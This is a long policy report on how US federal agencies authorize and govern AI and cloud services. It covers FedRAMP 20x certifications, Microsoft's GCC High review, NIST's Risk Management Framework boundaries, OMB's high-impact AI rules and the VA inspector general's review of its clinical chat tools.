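- It has the features that large organizations use to manage their staff's access, such as single sign-on and permissions based on a person's role, along with real-time analytics.
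- It keeps each customer's data separate, and nothing a model learns from training on those data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five large agencies want it, or the council specifically recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing set of contracts with vendors.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

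None of the five criteria covers the accuracy of the AI's answers or what happens in the systems that an agency connects to it. They leave these out because they decide which services FedRAMP reviews first, and FedRAMP is a security program. Accuracy falls under OMB's separate rules for high-impact AI. But a manager who hears that the government has "prioritized" and then "certified" an AI service could easily assume that someone had tested its answers.

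The new process was meant mainly to save time. GSA said it would cut the wait from months to a few weeks and also give a deeper understanding of providers' security choices. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, became the first service on the priority list in September 2025.

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, was the first AI company to complete the full process. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported on November 3 that Perplexity had earned the first Class C certification to comply fully with the new rules. The Marketplace listing is dated October 28, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). Perplexity said that the certification would help put "accurate SI" in the hands of public servants, but FedRAMP does not certify accuracy.

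Other well-known AI services were at earlier stages. Will reported that ChatGPT had a Class C certification and Google's Gemini for Government a Class B, both from the 20x pilot, which ran before the rules were final. Anthropic was among the providers of nearly 100 products that had begun the process. Seven services held the new Class A. No service had Class D certification through 20x. FedRAMP planned to open a Class D pilot only to providers that had earned a full Class C before December 2026.

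In a blog post that Will quotes, FedRAMP acknowledged that agencies were already making "wide-scale" use of services with pilot certifications, though it lacked the data to show how much. Wide use makes a product harder to refuse in later reviews, as FedRAMP had already found with Microsoft.

### The long review of Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government information. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal memos, emails, logs, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

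The Justice Department approved GCC High first. A firm hired by Microsoft assessed the product, the department evaluated it separately using FedRAMP's standards, and Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, authorized it in early 2020. That put it on the Marketplace as "in process". FedRAMP still had to review it, but other agencies could use it in the meantime, and the department's approval suggested to them that it met federal standards.

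FedRAMP's reviewers started in April 2020 and soon noticed that they had no data-flow diagrams, which trace information from one server to the next and mark where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, the reviewers could not tell whether information was exposed along the way. Microsoft said that drawing them for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption and decryption took place. Members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

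Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied "comprehensive documentation" throughout the review and had found other ways to share what FedRAMP wanted. John Bergin, the company's main contact for the review, compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise". He conceded that the drawings always lacked something, but said this was because no standard for them existed. According to the reviewers, FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template showing the detail it expected.

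The assessors Microsoft hired, first Coalfire and then Kratos, had doubts too. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both said privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence because it knew they might not want to raise them with a paying client. Kratos still recommended GCC High in its official assessment, so an agency that read only that document would not have learned of the doubts.

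Kratos disputes this account. It says it "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the diagrams that FedRAMP required. It does not consider its discussions with FedRAMP to be back-channeling. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed, though it gave some of its assessors more training. Coalfire did not respond to written questions. GSA said that an assessor with concerns should state them in a formal finding so that the provider can fix the problem.

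In the summer of 2023 the White House learned that Chinese state hackers had broken into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had already authorized. After a call with a White House official, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, believed he had support for holding every provider to the same standard. That October he ended the review of GCC High, so Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorization. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but they still did not have the diagrams.

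Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department took its side. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, supported him and criticized FedRAMP's work. She had a stake in the result because, as ProPublica points out, without FedRAMP's approval she would have to answer for a serious breach, and her department could not easily stop using the product.

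A new director, Pete Waterman, reopened the review in the summer of 2024. His team set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at evidence from Microsoft. It got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found "fundamental" problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

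FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. The team explained in its summary that refusing would affect the agencies already using the product, and that an authorization with conditions was a "better value". FedRAMP attached a report on the deficiencies, in which it warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to study the package carefully.

Microsoft said that it had never received the team's negative feedback and that it had met the conditions. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when the reporters described them. Rogers, who joined Microsoft in 2025, declined an interview but said through the company that she stood by the Justice Department's "rigorous evaluation" and that FedRAMP's approach had been misguided. Microsoft said her hiring was unrelated to the decisions on GCC High. GSA did not answer questions about the product but said that FedRAMP had strengthened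 its oversight since 2020. The Justice Department declined to comment.

Much of this account comes from former reviewers, who were on one side of the dispute. ProPublica did not report that anyone had broken into GCC High through the gaps the reviewers described. But Conrad's email and the 2024 summary support the main points, and Microsoft concedes that its drawings were not what FedRAMP had asked for.

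The case shows how approvals can depend on one another. Agencies adopted GCC High partly because the Justice Department had approved it, and FedRAMP then approved it largely because agencies had adopted it. In early 2025, the product had three approvals, from the department, the assessor and FedRAMP. FedRAMP's approval added little evidence that the product was secure, since its own reviewers had said they could not tell.

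The reviewers noticed the missing diagrams almost at once and kept asking for them for more than three years. They lacked the information to judge the risk, and by the end they had no practical power to refuse it. They would have had more power in 2020, when few agencies depended on the product.

The Justice Department later learned of a risk that the review had not brought to its attention. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers based in China to service government cloud systems. The department barred non-US citizens from such work without a waiver. According to a Justice employee, officials there learned from the report that the arrangement covered GCC High. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. The company has since ended the practice.

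The 2026 rules deal with part of the problem by requiring providers in Classes B to D to document every information flow and barring assessors from enforcing requirements that FedRAMP has not published. Microsoft could no longer say that nobody had told it to explain its data flows. But the documentation rule does not specify how detailed the explanation has to be, and FedRAMP has stopped issuing templates, so a similar dispute could happen again.

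Renee Dudley, who covers cybersecurity for ProPublica, compares the Trump administration's deals for low-priced AI tools with Microsoft's offer, earlier in the decade, of a free security upgrade and $150 million in technical services (*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, 2026). She warns that there is "no such thing as a free lunch". Low prices may also spread a tool through the government before anyone has finished checking it, which would put the reviewers of AI services in the position FedRAMP was in by 2024.

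### Judging security or supplying information

The dispute also exposed a disagreement about what FedRAMP is for. Young wrote that it must be "an expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves.

The same memorandum gives GSA's view some support. Young wrote that a FedRAMP authorization is not an endorsement and that each agency's authorizing official decides how much risk is acceptable at that agency. FedRAMP cannot know whether an agency will use a service for cafeteria menus or for the names of protected witnesses. If it simply called a service "secure enough", officials might feel they no longer had to think about their own use of it.

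But the memorandum also makes FedRAMP's director responsible for deciding how much risk is acceptable in anything that carries the program's name. Agencies depend on that decision. Many lack the staff for a thorough review of their own, according to ProPublica, and the presumption of adequacy discourages them from attempting one. It is hard to justify telling an agency to presume that an assessment is adequate if FedRAMP has not decided whether the service is secure. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the memorandum, said that after a security failure the public would not expect to hear that FedRAMP was "just a paper-pusher".

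GCC High fell short on either view. The reviewers could not vouch for its security, and they found that the missing documentation would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions", which GSA wants agencies to make. The best defense of the authorization is that FedRAMP disclosed the gaps, and that a sudden refusal could have disrupted several agencies without giving them anything safer to use, which may well have been true by December 2024. But a warning about unknown risks does little to help an authorizing official, who cannot weigh a risk that nobody has been able to describe.

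Young's view seems better for the cloud service itself. One expert team can examine a provider's servers more thoroughly than dozens of agencies can, and it has more influence over a company the size of Microsoft. Until FedRAMP has the staff for such an examination, an approver should not treat a certification as proof that its experts found the service secure. The approver can read the assessor's findings and any FedRAMP report on deficiencies, and can reject a package that is substantially deficient. GSA's view is right about the agency's own use, which FedRAMP would not examine even with a much larger staff. At the benefits agency, the authorizing official must still decide whether to accept the risk of connecting the assistant to the six systems.

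## Authorizing an agency system and drawing its boundary

The authorizing official at the benefits agency decides whether to connect the assistant to the six systems by following the Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote and OMB requires agencies to use. The current version, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), makes the authorizing official the only person in an agency who can accept the security and privacy risk of running a system. This directly addresses the criticism that fragmented approval leaves no one responsible for the risk. But an authorization to operate (ATO) covers only the components inside the *authorization boundary*, which the agency draws itself.

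### The seven steps

1. Prepare: the agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and draws the boundary.
2. Categorize: staff rate the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm that a loss of its information would do.
3. Select: they choose safeguards, which NIST calls *controls*, and adjust them to the system.
4. Implement: they put the controls in place and write down how each one works.
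5. Assess: an assessor checks that the controls work and have the intended effect.
6. Authorize: the authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Monitor: staff track changes to the system and its surroundings and keep checking the controls.

After preparing, an agency may repeat steps or take them out of order, which suits teams that build software in short cycles. Whatever the order, staff categorize, protect and assess only the system that the boundary defines. If the benefits agency leaves the route from documents to payments outside the boundary, the assessor will have no instruction to test that route.

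### What the official receives and can decide

The official bases the decision on an *authorization package*, which contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a "plan of action and milestones" for fixing known weaknesses. The system owner, who is responsible for buying and running the system, normally puts the package together. System owners tend to want their systems approved, so it helps that the authorizing official can demand further evidence. At the benefits agency, the official could ask for a record of what happened when staff sent a forged letter through all the connected systems.

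NIST lists four possible decisions. The official can issue an ATO, authorize a set of controls for other systems to share, authorize the use of a system that another organization has approved, or refuse. A refusal keeps a new system from starting and halts one already running. The official can delegate nearly all the work but not the decision or the signature.

An ATO can also carry conditions, such as an end date, a limit on the number of users or a ban on certain functions. The benefits agency's official could let the assistant summarize files and draft letters for 90 days but bar it from handling payments. Officials sometimes use a limited ATO to launch a system with known gaps, as they did with HealthCare.gov in 2013.

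### Why boundaries follow management lines

A system's boundary can contain people and procedures as well as technology. Drawing it too wide makes the assessment needlessly complicated, but drawing many narrow boundaries gives the agency more systems to manage separately and raises the cost of security and privacy work.

The usual test is whether the components are under "the same direct management", by which NIST means authority over their budget, program or operation. The test makes sense because an official who accepts the risk of a component should be able to order a repair and pay for it. NIST leaves the final choice to agencies, which can also consider whether the components serve the same mission, handle similar information, have similar security needs or run in similar environments.

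Different executives probably manage the benefits agency's assistant and its payment system, so the two would fall in separate boundaries under the management test. The test might also exclude the caseworkers if they belong to the benefits division and the assistant belongs to the IT office. If the agency instead put the caseworker's check of each proposed payment inside the assistant's boundary and listed it as a control, an assessor would have to find out whether the check works.

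NIST tells agencies to consider the risks of connections that cross a system's boundary, but leaves the risks of the connected system to that system's own authorization. The two sides often record their terms in an *interconnection security agreement*, which typically states what information will pass between them, how each side will protect it and whom to call if something goes wrong.

These agreements usually cover one connection at a time. Suppose one agreement requires uploaded documents to reach the assistant unaltered, and another requires a caseworker to approve any proposal before it changes a payment. If the thief's forged letter reaches the assistant unaltered and a caseworker approves the resulting proposal, the thief gets the money even though both sides have kept both agreements.

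### Safeguards that someone else operates

An *inherited control* is a safeguard that a system relies on but another system or provider operates. Common examples are server-room locks, staff screening and an agency-wide sign-in service. When an office provides such controls to many systems, NIST calls them common controls. A separate authorization covers them, and often a different official accepts the risk. The assessor of a system that inherits them does not test them again.

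Suppose that the assistant's security plan lists 200 controls. The figures are invented, except that the seven systems do form 21 pairs.

| Part of the deployment | Total | Within the assistant's own assessment | Left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls that the vendor operates | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Controls that the agency's central IT office operates | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Controls that the assistant's own team operates | 40 | 40 | 0 |
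| Pairs among the seven systems | 21 | 6 | 15 |

The assistant complies if the team's 40 controls pass and the approvals of the other 160 are current. Its assessor has tested a fifth of the controls and looked at fewer than a third of the pairs. Other officials will have approved any formal links among the remaining fifteen pairs. But documents and payments had no formal link before the assistant was introduced, so there may be no one responsible for assessing that pair.

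Inheriting controls is still sensible. A central office with specialists will usually run a better sign-in service than fifty project teams would, and testing that service fifty times would waste money. The system's assessor does not retest inherited controls, but the authorizing official has to review their current state.

An inherited control can work exactly as its own official approved it and still be wrong for a new use. The central IT office might scan every upload for viruses, and the assistant's team might list that scan as its safeguard against harmful documents. The scan would miss the forged letter, which contains no virus. An approver can catch this problem by asking what the operator of each important inherited control designed it to stop.

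### Who owns the risk between systems

Authorizing officials have much of what a risk owner needs. They can refuse a system, and they typically oversee its budget or run the operation it supports. They also have a little power beyond the system's boundary. For example, the assistant's authorizing official cannot order changes to the payment system but can forbid the assistant to connect to it. However, the official probably has no information about the route from documents to payments, because no one has tested it.

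NIST concedes in a footnote that authorizing officials may have "narrow or localized perspectives" and may take on risks for the whole organization without fully understanding them. Its remedy is the *risk executive (function)*, a person or group that looks at risk across the organization, including risks that build up over many systems. The agency head or the agency head's appointee leads it. It can promote joint authorizations and order a new authorization decision when a system's risk rises above what the official accepted. NIST does not require a particular person or group to hold the responsibility, so an agency can give it to a committee. The 2018 framework has no role for chief AI officers, a post that agencies created later.

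GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2019) compared the policies and procedures of 23 large civilian agencies with federal practice. Almost all of them, 22, had named a risk executive, but 11 of the 23 lacked a complete process for assessing agency-wide cybersecurity risk from the risks of individual systems. Thirteen lacked a complete process for coordinating cybersecurity with the management of other major risks. All 23 reported difficulty hiring and keeping key cybersecurity managers, and 18 had trouble getting good data on risk.

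At least seven of the 11 agencies later satisfied GAO that they had such a process, from the Agency for International Development in December 2019 to the Environmental Protection Agency in April 2026. But the Department of Transportation had still not completed its cybersecurity risk strategy in February 2025.

A process for combining risks may still miss interaction hazards. The Agency for International Development built a dashboard that scored its systems with a standard formula and also scored each bureau and the whole agency. If the benefits agency did the same and all seven systems scored well, the combined score would be good too, and the forged letter would still get through. VA came closer to examining how systems fit together, because its process included a review of its security architecture against likely threats. GAO accepted both processes, but its published updates do not mention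 whether either had found a hazard between systems.

### Signing together

In a *joint authorization*, two or more officials, from one agency or several, accept the risk of a system together and share responsibility for it. NIST expects them to agree on the system's impact level, its controls, the plan for assessing it, how to fix known weaknesses and how to monitor it. The authorization lasts only while they all agree, which in effect gives each a veto.

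At the benefits agency, the officials responsible for the assistant, documents and payments could jointly authorize the process for changing a bank account. Each could order repairs to one part of the process, and they would have to agree on a test of the whole. The payments official might well ask how anyone knows that a letter is genuine.

But shared responsibility can bring back the problem of many hands. Three officials might each assume that another had studied the test results, much like the people in Cymek's experiments who checked less when they had a partner. The agency could reduce this risk by having each official record what they personally examined. There is little public evidence on how often agencies use joint authorization or whether it catches more hazards than separate signatures do.

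### Reusing another agency's decision

An agency can also rely on another organization's authorization package and issue an *authorization to use*. The agency's own official must first review the package and consider how old it is, whether the system will run in a different environment and how sensitive the information will be. If the agency plans to connect the system to one of its own, it must also consider the risk of doing so. An authorization to use does not need an end date.

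The Pentagon calls this kind of reuse *reciprocity* and has had trouble getting its components to practice it. MeriTalk reports that an audit found the US Transportation Command and the Defense Health Agency had used reciprocity when authorizing systems, while the Defense Logistics Agency and the Defense Human Resources Activity had not. The Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General recommended sharing more documents in the department's authorization database, appointing staff to look for reusable approvals and authorizing more common controls. The two agencies that had not used reciprocity started making such changes during the audit. A later department memo ordered components to reuse one another's work unless the cybersecurity risk was too great, and told officials to take disputes they could not resolve to the department's chief information officer.

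A different audit found that officials trusted earlier approvals too much. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examined the use of commercial cloud services by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Both FedRAMP and the department had already approved the services. Nextgov's *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds* (2023) reports that the officials who authorized their use had not reviewed all the required documents, which left the armed forces unaware of vulnerabilities. According to passages quoted by the technology site The Stack, staff had relied on the earlier approvals "without review", and the three cloud services had significant vulnerabilities that no one had dealt with. The number of vulnerabilities is redacted in the public version of the audit.

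The auditors picked five systems without statistical sampling, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They did find that officials in all four services could sign an ATO without reading everything they were supposed to. Orders to reuse more approvals will save work, but they could make this worse unless someone also checks that officials read the packages.

### Choosing between the four

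| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow boundary | One official knows the system well and can order repairs; the assessment is comparatively quick | Routes through other systems fall outside it |
| Wide boundary | One official answers for the connected systems, and the assessor can examine the links between them | It costs more, and the official may have no authority over some of the parts |
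| Joint authorization | Officials with authority over every part take part, and each can withdraw | It takes longer to agree, and each official may rely on the others |
| Reuse of another agency's decision | The agency avoids repeating a sound assessment | The other agency had different connections, and officials may not read its package |

A wide boundary can be practical because an agency can divide a large system into subsystems. The whole system takes the impact level of its most sensitive part, but the agency does not have to apply the strictest controls everywhere. NIST tells agencies to look carefully at the links between subsystems. In its example, an agency splits a large internal network into segments and rates each one separately. The controls chosen for one segment may be too weak for the rest and give an attacker a way in. This is an interaction hazard, though NIST does not use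 the term.

The benefits agency could also combine these choices by reusing the assessment of the vendor's cloud service, keeping a narrow boundary for summaries and draft letters, and requiring a joint authorization before the assistant may propose changes to bank accounts. That seems better than a single wide boundary around all seven systems, which would include many harmless connections and make one official answer for systems that other executives run. Requiring joint authorization for every connection would take a great deal of senior officials' time, but joint authorization is worthwhile where information from one system can cause a costly or irreversible change in another.

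### The Pentagon's new framework

The Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct on September 24, 2025, to replace its version of the Risk Management Framework. The construct's five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operate. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, says one reason for the change is that staff had often treated the ATO as an endpoint. Thomas wants them to stop thinking of a "three-year approval process" and treat security as a continuous state.

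The new construct in DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* keeps much of the old framework. Its chart matches all seven of NIST's steps to the five phases and puts "Authorize" in the onboarding phase, so the construct still has a place for an official's decision to accept risk.

None of the ten principles that the trade site ExecutiveGov lists for the construct is specifically about interactions between systems. Two of them, "enterprise services and inheritance" and reciprocity, encourage components to rely on controls and approvals that others manage. The DoD CIO also wants commanders to understand cyber risk to their missions accurately. Since a mission usually depends on several systems, this could lead the department to examine how those systems work together. The public material consists mostly of announcements, charts and general principles, so it is too early to say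 whether it will.

### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is adapting its controls to AI through *overlays*, which adjust its general catalogue to a particular kind of system. After publishing a concept paper in August 2025, it aimed to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it instead issued an annotated outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), and asked for comments to help it write the draft. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that scores claims for fraud. The project took a new name on October 20, 2026, and its page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists nothing newer.

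The five proposed overlays would cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and the developers of AI. The ones for generative assistants and single agents would suit the benefits agency best. The overlay for groups of agents might address hazards that arise when one agent passes work to another, but the agency's assistant works with six ordinary systems and a caseworker rather than with other agents.

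All five focus on keeping information confidential, correct and available. An overlay could still help with the forged letter, for instance by calling for the assistant to mark any fact that comes only from an unverified upload, so the caseworker knows to phone the claimant. But an agency would apply the overlay to the assistant's own controls, and someone would still have to test the route through to payments. NIST also lets organizations use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. For now, the benefits agency would have to choose its AI controls from the general catalogue.

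## Classifying the use, protecting privacy and buying the tool

An ATO covers whether the benefits agency accepts the security and privacy risk of running the assistant, not whether caseworkers should act on its output. The AI office considers that second question when it classifies the use, while the privacy office reviews the personal information involved and the purchasing office agrees on terms with the vendor. All three offices need to know what staff will do with the tool, which is hard to predict because the assistant will attempt almost any text task.

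### What makes a use high-impact

In M-25-21, OMB calls AI high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to services. The word "a" means the output does not have to be the only reason for a decision. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

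OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several would cover the benefits agency's work, such as deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits and detecting fraud. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule the decision at any time. But the presumption, like the definition of high-impact, covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an official can avoid both by denying that the output plays this role.

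At the benefits agency, a change of bank account has a significant effect because it determines whether a claimant gets paid. Whether the assistant's output is a principal basis for the change depends on how caseworkers use it. It is if they read only the summary and the proposal before approving, but it may not be if they also open the original letter and phone the claimant. The official who classifies the use before launch has to guess what caseworkers will do when they are busy.

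### The seven minimum practices

High-impact uses have to meet seven practices. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Practice | What OMB asks for | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests and plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Send forged letters as well as genuine ones through the assistant |
| AI impact assessment | Purpose, data, effects on the public, costs, an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Estimate what a wrong account change would cost a claimant |
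| Monitoring | Checks for harm and for changes in the AI, its data or its setting | Watch for a rise in account changes after launch |
| Training | Regular training specific to the tool | Teach caseworkers that a clear summary does not make a letter genuine |
| Human oversight | Suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Hold the first payment to any new account |
| Appeals | Timely human review for people whom a decision harms | Give claimants with missing payments a person to call |
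| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment | Let caseworkers report proposals that looked wrong |

An agency that cannot see the vendor's code or model may test the service from the outside by asking it questions and observing the answers.

An imaginative team that followed these practices would have a good chance of catching the forged letter. OMB treats outputs that contribute to harmful decisions as a source of AI risk, and the letter fits that description. But M-25-21 does not require testers to follow an output past the caseworker and into the payment system, so a team could comply by showing only that the assistant's summaries are highly accurate.

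### Pilots and waivers

OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People must be able to opt out where possible, and agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense because a small trial can reveal problems that no assessment would predict. But OMB sets no maximum size or length, and a pilot with twenty caseworkers could still send money to a thief.

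A chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular application if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must publish a summary.

Agencies made little use of waivers in the first year. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes just one, in which the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

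The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since given its chief AI officer a broader power than OMB's waiver, which covers only the minimum practices. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, the officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses.

### Whether a human reviewer changes the answer

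Agencies have disagreed most about the phrase "a principal basis". In August 2026 OPM told other agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, even though OMB's presumed categories include hiring. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that OPM reasons as follows. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, that work supplies "the decision's own justification". OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

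Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Alder that the guidance was generally a positive step but that this part worried him. An AI that summarizes and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets hired, yet the agency could skip the safeguards. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, similarly accuses Homeland Security of avoiding the stricter class by pointing to the person who reviews the output.

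OPM's condition is stricter than its critics suggest if agencies take the word "independently" seriously. The caseworker who approves the forged letter's bank account has compared the assistant's proposal only with the assistant's summary. That is not an independent review of the supporting data, so by OPM's reasoning the use would be high-impact. But an agency can promise an independent review on paper and never find out whether it happens. In the children's hospital where researchers watched nurses give medicine, staff independently checked only 1% of the doses that required a double-check. An approver could ask the agency to slip some false proposals into the caseworkers' queue and count how many they reject.

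The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varies widely between agencies. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out* compares the 2025 inventories, the lists of AI uses that agencies publish each year. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classed two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, compared with 23% of uses at Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at VA. HHS had presumed another 13 uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not. It did not put a planned tool that would "do the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays in either category.

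Some of the variation must come from differences in the agencies' work, and FedScoop could not tell whether HHS had misclassified anything. A case at the Small Business Administration (SBA) is clearer evidence of disagreement about the rule itself. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the use was not high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. Its inspector general thought the use was high-impact. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes both loans and fraud detection, which favors the inspector general's view. SBA had not listed the pilot in its inventory and had not yet convened its AI governance board. It agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact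 uses.

### One tool, many uses

OMB's rules apply to each use of AI, but agencies often approve a whole tool. The difference hardly matters for a program that only reads mammograms. It matters more for a general-purpose assistant, which might help with a meeting agenda and a denial of benefits on the same morning.

Other rules also treat everyday AI tools as a lesser concern. The law firm Covington (2025) reads OMB's policies as aimed at software used mainly for its AI, rather than software that merely includes some. The federal definition of an AI system, which OMB repeats, excludes common commercial products such as word processors. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that OMB gave widely used commercial AI tools their own category in the 2025 inventory so agencies could focus on more specialized and high-impact uses. This saves agencies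 from listing each routine use, such as drafting an email, but they can more easily overlook when staff start using an everyday tool for serious decisions.

Suppose the benefits agency's AI office classed the summaries as ordinary and the payment proposals as high-impact. A caseworker then asks the assistant whether a claimant still qualifies for benefits, and it gives a confident answer. The caseworker has created a new use, in a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact. OMB treats a significant change in an AI's purpose as a modification that calls for reassessment, but the AI office will not know of the change unless someone reports it or the office looks at what caseworkers are typing.

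### The chat tools at Veterans Affairs

VA faced this problem with the two chat tools that its clinicians were using with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The inspector general began a review in October 2025 and issued a warning before the review was finished (VA OIG, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The chief AI officer and the acting director of the National AI Institute, an office with three staff, were driving the health system's AI work through an informal collaboration. The health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

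The full review followed in June 2026. VA OIG could not determine how many clinicians used the tools for medical work, because VA had no means of measuring it. One discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days, but that figure does not show how many of them were treating patients. The shared prompts gave a better idea of what people did with the tools, and 79 of the 135 were clinical. Staff who share prompts are probably keener than most, so the proportion may be different for other staff.

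VA's leaders had likened the tools to search engines, but the inspectors found the comparison flawed because a search engine finds pages that someone else wrote, while a chat tool can turn the transcript of an appointment into a new entry for the medical record. Ambient AI Scribe, the note-writing tool that VA did class as high-impact, does much the same by listening to the appointment.

The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to help go through interview transcripts and other evidence for the review. They checked its output against the originals and concluded that their use was not high-impact, which seems right. Clinicians had the same tool, so its name alone could not have determined the class.

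The inspectors cited a 2025 study of AI-written clinical notes by Elham Asgari and colleagues. It found a hallucination (made-up content) rate of 1.5%, and that 44% of the hallucinations were serious, meaning they might affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. The rate of each kind of serious error was therefore well under 1%, but these errors could add up across a large health system. The wording of a prompt also affects the error rate, and VA neither curated nor evaluated the prompts its staff were sharing.

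One VA leader explained the approach to the inspectors by saying the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 does tell agencies to cut unnecessary requirements and let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level. But it describes those officials as trained and accountable people who can assess and reduce the risk. A busy doctor can correct a draft note but has no way to learn how often the tool gets such notes wrong.

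It would also have been hard to learn from mistakes, because a safety manager might record an incident by what happened to the patient without mentioning the chat tool. The patient safety center had seen part of this problem, and in 2025 it asked to add AI to the list of causes on the incident form. The Defense Health Agency, which shares the form with VA, received the request, but no formal decision followed.

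The inspector general made three recommendations to the head of the health system:

- review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible and set out who oversees them
- evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should also apply to the chat tools
- build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programs and train staff to report problems

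In response, the health system promised guidance that would require performance tests and impact assessments for chat tools used for specified clinical purposes, with penalties for misuse. The patient safety center now plans to add AI to the incident form. VA OIG lists all three recommendations as open.

The inspectors did not measure injuries, and their evidence does not show whether the chat tools made worse notes than tired doctors write unaided.

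Defining permissible uses, as the inspector general recommended, is probably the best available answer for general-purpose tools. Classifying the whole tool by its most serious use would require an impact assessment even for drafting meeting agendas. A list of permitted uses takes less work, but it is effective only if someone checks how people use the tool. The benefits agency could read a random sample of its caseworkers' prompts every month, with the privacy office's agreement.

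### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had a year to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had done. Some of their answers are below, along with what their inventories showed that month.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had met every requirement; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
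| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but had not finished the monitoring plan or the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
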